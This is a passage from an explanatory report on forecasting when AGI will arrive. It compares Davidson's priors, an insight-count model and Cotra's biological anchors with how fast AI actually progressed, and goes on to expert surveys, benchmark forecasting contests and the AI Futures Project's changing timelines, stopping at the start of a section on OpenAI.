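After 64 years of failure, the estimated chance of success in a given year has fallen only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the task to take centuries would not be surprised by this. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5 percent must have started with a very low estimate, since the failures so far don't lower it that far.

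The forecast then depends almost entirely on N. Davidson estimates 1/N from four groups of comparable cases. He most trusts the group of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures that such a list omits. His estimates from this group are 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic). Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a value below 1/130. Technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 suggest one below 1/100, since a higher figure would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade. Mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

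Besides a year, Davidson tries two other definitions of a trial: a 1 percent increase in the total research done so far, and a 1 percent increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years to 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by then rises from 4 percent with yearly trials to 8 percent with research and 15 percent with compute. Combining the three, with a 10 percent starting weight on AGI being impossible, he arrives at 8 percent and finds anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

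Davidson's method deliberately ignores how AI works and how close it has come to the goal. This keeps the forecaster from inventing a list of missing steps, but it also discards what many people consider the best evidence. The method also treats a goal that needs one more idea the same as a goal that needs five. Davidson tested models in which several steps must happen in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The results are close because these models also treat the number of remaining steps as unknown, so after enough time the next step could always be the last. Someone with good evidence that three particular ideas are missing would get a different answer.

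### Mathematical conjectures as a stand-in

Davidson takes his figure for conjectures from the research group AI Impacts, and he considers its data the best of the four but the least relevant. According to Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group collected in 2014 conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when each was posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. It then used a standard statistical method to estimate what fraction stays open after a given time, including the unsolved conjectures in the calculation. The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years.

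A constant hazard rate produces an exponential curve. A half-life of 117 years means a rate of 0.693/117, or about 1 in 170 per year, which gives a notable conjecture a 3 percent chance of being solved within any five years. Bergal warns of several distortions. For example, people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and a problem may be famous because it is unusually hard. The group offered the number as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble problems in mathematics.

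AI has since disrupted this base rate. According to Scientific American, language models at first helped with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly by improving literature searches, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models then solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems, with varying degrees of autonomy. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a major open problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Stuff's *New age of mathematics may be dawning thanks to AI* (2026) describes a steady stream of further results, although as of July people still produced most newly published mathematics.

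The half-life of 117 years comes from a period when only people looked for proofs. If AI multiplied the rate by ten, the chance that a given conjecture falls within five years would rise from 3 to about 26 percent, and forecasters could not have predicted the change from two centuries of earlier data. They can adapt to it more easily if they measure trials in research effort rather than years, but they then have to work out how much human effort an AI system is equivalent to.

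The lesson for AI breakthroughs is less direct, because mathematicians or a computer can check a proof step by step, while a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works at scale. The rate at which AI settles conjectures could therefore rise much faster than the rate at which anyone finds better ways to build AI. Still, it has clearly been wrong to assume that the rate of discovery stays constant while the tools for making discoveries change.

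### Counting the missing insights

The Median Group, a small research group, built a model in 2018 on the premise that progress in AI comes from accumulating insights. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources. The group thought more computing power alone would not be enough. It compiled a list of major technical insights from the field's history and asked users to guess what fraction of the necessary insights researchers had already found.

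Epoch AI's review of forecasting models explains how a date follows from that guess. The list contains discoveries that the group judged at least as significant as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor. The group fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, so it assumed that insights arrive at a constant pace. If researchers have taken T years to find a fraction f of them, the time left is

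T × (1 − f)/f

Suppose, for simplicity, that the count of insights started from zero in 1945 and ran for 73 years, to 2018. Someone who thinks the field has found 90 percent of the insights would then expect to wait about eight years for the rest. At 50 percent the wait is 73 years, and at 10 percent it is 657. The historical list supplies the pace, but the date depends almost entirely on the guess about what share has been found.

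Users who don't want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which spreads the probability over a very wide range. Under it, the chance that the field will need more than m times as many insights as it has now is m<sup>−a</sup>, where a is a constant. With the simplified count from 1945, setting a to 0.22 gives a chance of AGI of about 3 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100. Epoch AI lists close to the same output for the model, at 4, 8 and 15 percent. The median date is later than the year 3000, which reflects the choice of distribution more than anything about AI, because the distribution allows for a total hundreds of times larger than the present count.

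Epoch AI notes that progress could depart from the straight line in either direction, slowing if researchers have already found the easy insights and speeding up if more people and money go into the search. Counting insights as equal units is also misleading, because the transformer alone supplied most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Any such count is probably incomplete for the latest years, since insights are usually recognized late. Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five formal models and together gave this one only 3 percent.

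The model is more useful than these results suggest for dating the next insight rather than the last one. The average wait for another discovery on the scale of the LSTM is one divided by the slope of the line, regardless of how many insights remain. However, the threshold is low enough to include ideas that wouldn't change most plans.

### Biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s, published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, uses compute to set the date. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec took a similar approach in 1988, when he used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain, which is far more than the compute needed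 to run one.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain performs perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times as much to do the same work. She then used known relationships between a network's size and its training to estimate a total of 10<sup>30</sup>, 10<sup>33</sup> or 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, depending on whether the system had to learn from feedback that arrives within minutes, hours or years. She added three other reference points, or "anchors": a human lifetime of learning (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP), a calculation based on the size of the human genome (10<sup>33</sup>) and all the nervous activity of animals over evolution (10<sup>41</sup>). She gave each of the six estimates a weight between 5 and 30 percent and kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all were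 too low.

Three trends then make the required compute affordable. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, cheaper chips reduce its price, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and double every two years after that. If algorithms also improve by 30 percent a year, the largest budget covers the required compute in about 2040. If they improve threefold a year instead, it does so in about 2030.

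This simplified version of one anchor shows that new ideas enter the model as a smooth yearly percentage, just as falling chip prices do. Cotra also recognized a second kind of progress, a "breakthrough" that makes an impossible training run feasible, but the smooth improvement moved her forecast forward year by year. As Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the original report gave about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Transformative AI means AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

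Epoch AI's review puts the models side by side, although they forecast slightly different things:

| Model | Assumption about new ideas | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | None; each trial has the same unknown chance of success | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Insight model | A fixed number, found at a steady pace | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Biological anchors | A steady yearly saving in compute | 8% | 47% | 78% |

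The models' forecasts are nearly the same for 2030 but differ enormously for 2050. Epoch AI suggests that the later dates mostly reflect futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Cotra's model doesn't include such breakthroughs. It assumes that existing methods and gradual improvements to them will be enough once someone can afford the necessary compute.

### Yudkowsky's objection

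Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the compute AGI needs depends on the method, which nobody knows yet. A brain and a computer program may use calculation so differently that the figure for one is little help in estimating the other. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist notes that the Moon travels through space and is more than 2,000 miles wide, then extrapolates the growth in ship sizes to the year when a ship will be that wide. The trend is real, but it can't predict when someone will invent the rocket that space travel requires.

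In Alexander's 2022 post, Open Philanthropy's side replies that the model fits past progress well. Alexander answers on Yudkowsky's behalf that the model covers ordinary progress in algorithms but leaves out paradigm changes, which have happened before. That omission alone would only make the forecast less certain, but Yudkowsky also said that AI would come earlier than the forecast.

His reasoning was that there are two routes to an early date. Deep learning might succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or, if it didn't, the many people looking for something better would probably find it before the 2050s. A constant hazard rate can be added to a compute forecast to show how much this matters. If F is the chance that existing methods succeed by a given date, and a new paradigm that would also suffice arrives at rate r, the chance that at least one route works is

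1 − (1 − F) × exp(−rt)

Cotra's estimate for the 16 years to 2036 is 15 percent. If breakthroughs come once a decade but only one in five would be enough, r is 0.02 and the chance rises to 38 percent. The two routes may not be independent, because if deep learning failed, more people would look for alternatives, but that would strengthen Yudkowsky's case.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defended biological anchors differently. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, he called it the best available method for a single estimate, and he later argued that its purpose was "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. On this view, the calculation shows that AI developers will probably reach some of the more extreme compute milestones within the century. A new idea might make AI arrive earlier, but the case for AI this century doesn't depend on one. This defence is reasonable,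 but limited, because it concedes that the median, which was the number people quoted, is a poor guide for anyone who needs to know how soon AI could arrive.

### The parameter that proved wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. Alexander relied on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 model by Davidson, with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithmic progress of 30 percent a year, and the measured rate was about 200 percent, a tripling each year.

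Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecasters expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew as fast as they had expected the combined total to grow. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the yearly error. Compounded over five years, the error made the forecast too low by a factor of more than 200. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in the measured rates.

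The mistake can be traced to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a goal as broad as transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have adjusted in the other direction. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and later research found progress up to ten times faster on harder tasks.

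The blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that an elaborate model like Cotra's could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn reworked the model to give earlier dates. By December 2023 he thought that even the dates from his aggressive version were too late, and his median was 2030 or sooner. He also complained that Cotra had entered important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers instead of using ranges that changed over time to show how uncertain they were. Cotra's published model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

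Ordinary robustness tests of the model had not revealed the problem. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the assumed spending, slowed the fall in compute prices and used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate of algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because his changes partly cancelled out and even the faster rate was well below a tripling of efficiency every year.

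A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date in the 2050s, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another number to bring the date back. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of its kind and even rounding its result up would have given dates that were much too late. Cotra did mention one other, a 2013 survey of six fields, but it pointed to similar or slower progress. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the model left more room for judgement than Alexander had suggested. The suspicion is hard to test, and a poor choice of data is enough to explain most of the error.

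Whether the outcome supports Yudkowsky depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Alexander judged in early 2026 that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred, but that Yudkowsky's argument for dates before 2050 was basically right, because deep learning had paid off quickly. Alexander saw two bends in the historical trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, a change Cotra had already included, and reasoning models arrived in 2024. He thought reasoning models had too small an effect to matter on a scale of many powers of ten.

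*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes this, arguing that letting models compute for longer before they answer was "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress did not slow. A commenter replied that the new method had given about two years of progress almost for free but would not change the long-run trend, since longer answers soon become expensive. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models also improve faster than other models, which is evidence against the commenter's claim about the trend.

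The same essay also questions averaging many rough estimates. If a calculation multiplies five numbers, and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This is why quick estimates often work. They fail when the forecaster doesn't know what one of the numbers depends on, because that error has no limit. The essay's example is the evolutionary anchor, in which over 90 percent of the computation belongs to nematode worms. Alexander counters that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them hardly changes the date. His arithmetic is right, but he admits that the average may have matched the most plausible anchor by luck.

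Cotra's model underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, which was its stand-in for new ideas, because improvements within the existing paradigm came faster than expected. Raising that rate from 30 percent to 200 percent corrects the date, but the model still treats compute and algorithms as separate trends. If some ideas become more valuable as training runs grow, the two trends are linked, and a forecast that kept algorithmic efficiency tripling through a slowdown in spending would be too early.

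## What do experts expect, and how well have they foreseen earlier advances?

All the forecasting models depend on somebody's judgement of how much is still missing from AI. Most researchers who answer surveys think that today's methods need at least one more important idea. Since 2021, both AI specialists and professional forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. They failed to foresee some new techniques, but more often they knew of an idea, or something close to it, and misjudged how much it would achieve.

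### What researchers think is missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report's list of missing abilities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, includes long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends). More than 60 percent also thought that symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would play an important role in any system that reasons like a person.

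The question did not include a date, so the 76 percent doesn't show that respondents think AGI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who thought AGI needed one more idea on the scale of the reasoning model, and expected that idea within two years, would also answer "unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. OpenAI had released o1 only six months before the report came out, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether its training method counted as current.

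The sample also leans towards people outside the companies that train the leading models. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67 percent of respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI warns that these people selected themselves, and the 76 percent may likewise come from fewer than 475 people. The report also says that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and learned to avoid speculating about the future. That habit could make academics too cautious, while company leaders have commercial reasons to be too confident.

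Three prominent researchers have given reasons for thinking that something is missing from current AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He argued that this was because models generalize far worse than people. They can do very well on tests that resemble their training, yet make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away.

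Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, called the transformer and current approaches incompatible with human-level intelligence in October 2024, according to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*. He thinks text holds too little information about how the physical world behaves. In 2022 he gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed this fact was so obvious that no text explained it and no language model would ever learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year. LeCun kept his general view and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in an environment. GPT-4's answer weakens the claim that text can't teach such facts, but it doesn't show whether text is an efficient way to learn them.

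Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He expects scaling to be a large part of the path to AGI but thinks one or two further breakthroughs may also be needed. His standard for AGI is unusually high, since he wants a system that can come up with an important conjecture as well as prove one. In autumn 2024 he said AGI was perhaps ten years away, and by January 2025 he had shortened this to three to five years. At Davos in January 2026 he gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, about the same date as his 2025 estimate. Someone can therefore believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon.

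OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doesn't expect the transformer to be the final design, though his company has invested heavily in it. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes his bet, made to students, that another architecture will bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its research on architectures, according to 凤凰网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). The hire is better evidence of what the company believes than Altman's remark, but neither shows when the search will succeed.

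### The mathematics forecast of 2021

The best-documented failure to foresee progress concerns MATH, a benchmark of 12,000 competition problems for school students. In August 2021 the best published system solved 6.9 percent of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had made the benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that they expected 12.7 percent by mid-2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic because they expected AI to pass 50 percent by 2025, three years later than it did.

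The winning system was Minerva, which Google announced the day the forecast closed. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took PaLM, an existing language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They processed the web pages in a way that preserved the formulas, which ordinary cleaning would have damaged. Minerva wrote out its working, following four solved examples in its prompt. It attempted each problem 64 times and gave the most common answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers are less likely to match one another than correct ones.

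| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| The same model after further training on mathematical text | 33.6% |
| The same again, with a majority vote | 50.3% |

Of the 43-point improvement, the larger general model accounted for about 2 points, the mathematical text 25 and the vote 17. Adding the steps in a different order would change the split, and the effect of writing out the working is not listed separately. Size alone clearly wasn't enough, since the smallest Minerva, with a single attempt at each problem, scored 14.1 percent and beat a plain PaLM model more than 60 times as large.

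The forecasters failed to foresee some new techniques and underestimated how well existing ones would work. Researchers did not publish the majority vote, or the best-known method for getting a model to write out its reasoning, until 2022. But training on text from a particular field, which produced the largest share of the gain, was already familiar in 2021. Google solved half the problems in MATH without a new paradigm, by combining several fairly simple techniques in a large model. Together they worked much better than people expected.

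Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond AI.

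A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters could improve their forecasts by looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, scores had gone from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the first paper. When few people have tried a problem, a low score is weak evidence of how hard it is. However, forecasters in the same contest slightly overestimated progress on recognizing images altered to fool the system.

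Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for mid-2023 and published his reasoning. The result on MATH, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his prediction, so he had been slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning, and had expected only some of them to work, but most did. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text, and that the next record might come from a system with less specialised training than Minerva.

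The Hypermind forecasters made a different mistake on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. In the summer of 2022, they predicted a lower score for the following year than developers could have achieved by combining existing systems. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, but Steinhardt had already calculated that combining Minerva with DeepMind's Chinchilla would give 74.2 percent. The actual score fell far outside the forecasters' range.

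### Olympiad gold and the panel of 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a much larger tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or other risks. Others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their predictions with what happened on the first 38 questions to reach an answer. The institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI progress that then occurred:

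| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events given a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so one surprise doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they aren't independent, because all four depended on progress in language models. The olympiad result favours the specialists over the superforecasters by a ratio of only about four to one, and neither group expected it.

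Forecasters probably missed the olympiad result for a different reason than they missed the MATH result. The systems that reached gold in 2025 were reasoning models, and in 2022 nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could produce long and reliable chains of reasoning in a language model, so forecasters lacked an important idea, or at least evidence that it would work. On MATH, many of them needed only a better estimate of what had already been done. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55 percent, barely above what Minerva reached in mid-2022. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and suggests that the specialists may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

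Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks. The tournament therefore gives no reason to place special trust in either group's views on distant breakthroughs.

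The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of specialists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's survey from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. Both groups gave a median chance of 80 percent. The median year was 2050 for specialists and 2047 for superforecasters.

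These years assume that AGI comes this century, which the typical specialist considered 80 percent likely. Combining the typical answers gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and about a 20 percent chance before 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent). The definition of AGI also excludes a system that does brilliant research but fails in a few office jobs, so the dates are a poor guide to when AI might transform science or its own development.

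Progress was already outpacing the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls to 80 percent. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median specialist expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and got 3.1 hours, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had come within three weeks. Superforecasters were now slightly more optimistic than specialists about such tests, the reverse of 2022, so they may have learned from their earlier errors.

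Individual mathematicians have been similarly surprised. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, began a discussion to challenge what he saw as exaggerated predictions about AI. It led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

### Advances that came late

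Developers of self-driving cars made the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. None of this happened on time. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but only in a limited area, and it spread to other cities much more slowly than those promises implied.

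The forecasters in these cases were right that deep learning was an important idea. It greatly improved a car's ability to recognize its surroundings. But a car that handles 99 percent of situations isn't ready to drive alone, and the remaining rare situations proved hard to find and solve. A driverless taxi has to be reliable almost all the time, whereas a benchmark score can jump as soon as a model gets half the questions right. The people making the promises also had cars to sell or investors to persuade, unlike the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest.

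Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual amount at 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. They may have erred in opposite directions because a company can train and release a language model within months, while carbon capture requires factories.

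### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Within two years, forecasters who follow AI closely have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) laid out a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. Its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not much before it. Many readers, however, took the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

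*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the median forecasts of two project members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for when AGI will arrive. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures are based on a later update that moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

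| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both had already changed their forecasts a lot. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and he brought it forward to 2050 in July 2022 because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU".

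During 2025, the dates moved later for several reasons. Lifland cited corrections to the project's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had doubted Anthropic's early date for powerful AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might let AI complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. The length of task AI could complete doubled about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but there was no very large jump. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. By July 2026, a preliminary estimate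 had raised this to 75 percent.

Forecasts moved earlier again in spring 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new dates for a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, instead of the five and a half he had previously assumed.

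Part of the change came from judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so he cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder must be able to complete from three years of one person's work to one year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what length of task corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite length did. They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and the dates became only slightly earlier.

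The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 percent. They now thought AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

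That conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and a speedup near the bottom of METR's range would be much less surprising. Some of the project's simpler calculations, such as extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, also give late 2027, though others give dates as late as mid-2028. The methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

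Other forecasters moved in the same directions at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* compares published forecasts and shows that only one person moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were watching the same few measurements. The project changed its forecasts after April 2025 because its members revised their estimates of how much existing methods could do and how much AI was already helping to improve those methods. None of its reasons was the discovery of a new idea.

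### The transformer wager

One public bet tests whether forecasters can tell when a new architecture will arrive. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks. Jonathan Frankle, a machine-learning researcher at the company MosaicML, bet that it will. Sasha Rush, whom Stanford's CS224U podcast introduced as a professor at Cornell Tech and a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it won't.

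With less than four weeks left, Frankle is very likely to win. Nearly all the leading models still used the transformer in June 2026, according to 凤凰网, and a replacement would have to appear and take most of the records within the month. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a nearly identical question in 2024, and by November 2025 its 19 forecasters had put the chance at 98 percent. The play-money market on Manifold was at 64 percent in April 2026, up from 56 percent earlier. Doubt about the wording may explain some of the difference. Traders had asked how to count hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes transformer layers with other kinds, and the judges will have to decide whether these are "Transformer-like".

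Forecasters have done well for years at predicting whether the transformer would remain the leading AI architecture. On Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), they gave a 90 percent chance that such designs would still lead in December 2025. But someone who foresaw this could still have been far off in forecasting olympiad gold, because the reasoning model kept the architecture and changed the training. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

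## Does the acceleration of 2026 come from AI systems doing AI research?

Forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 mainly because they thought AI systems were already speeding up AI research. Later that month OpenAI published figures showing its models' pretraining improving several times as fast as before, and Anthropic published its own figures in December. If AI systems caused the acceleration, better systems could speed up research further, and one of them might find the next conceptual breakthrough. Progress may instead slow down again if the acceleration came from people, through a few discoveries or a burst of spending. AI help probably explains much of Anthropic's current speed, but other causes seem to have started the acceleration. There is little evidence so far that AI can produce ideas as important as the transformer.

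### OpenAI's loss record

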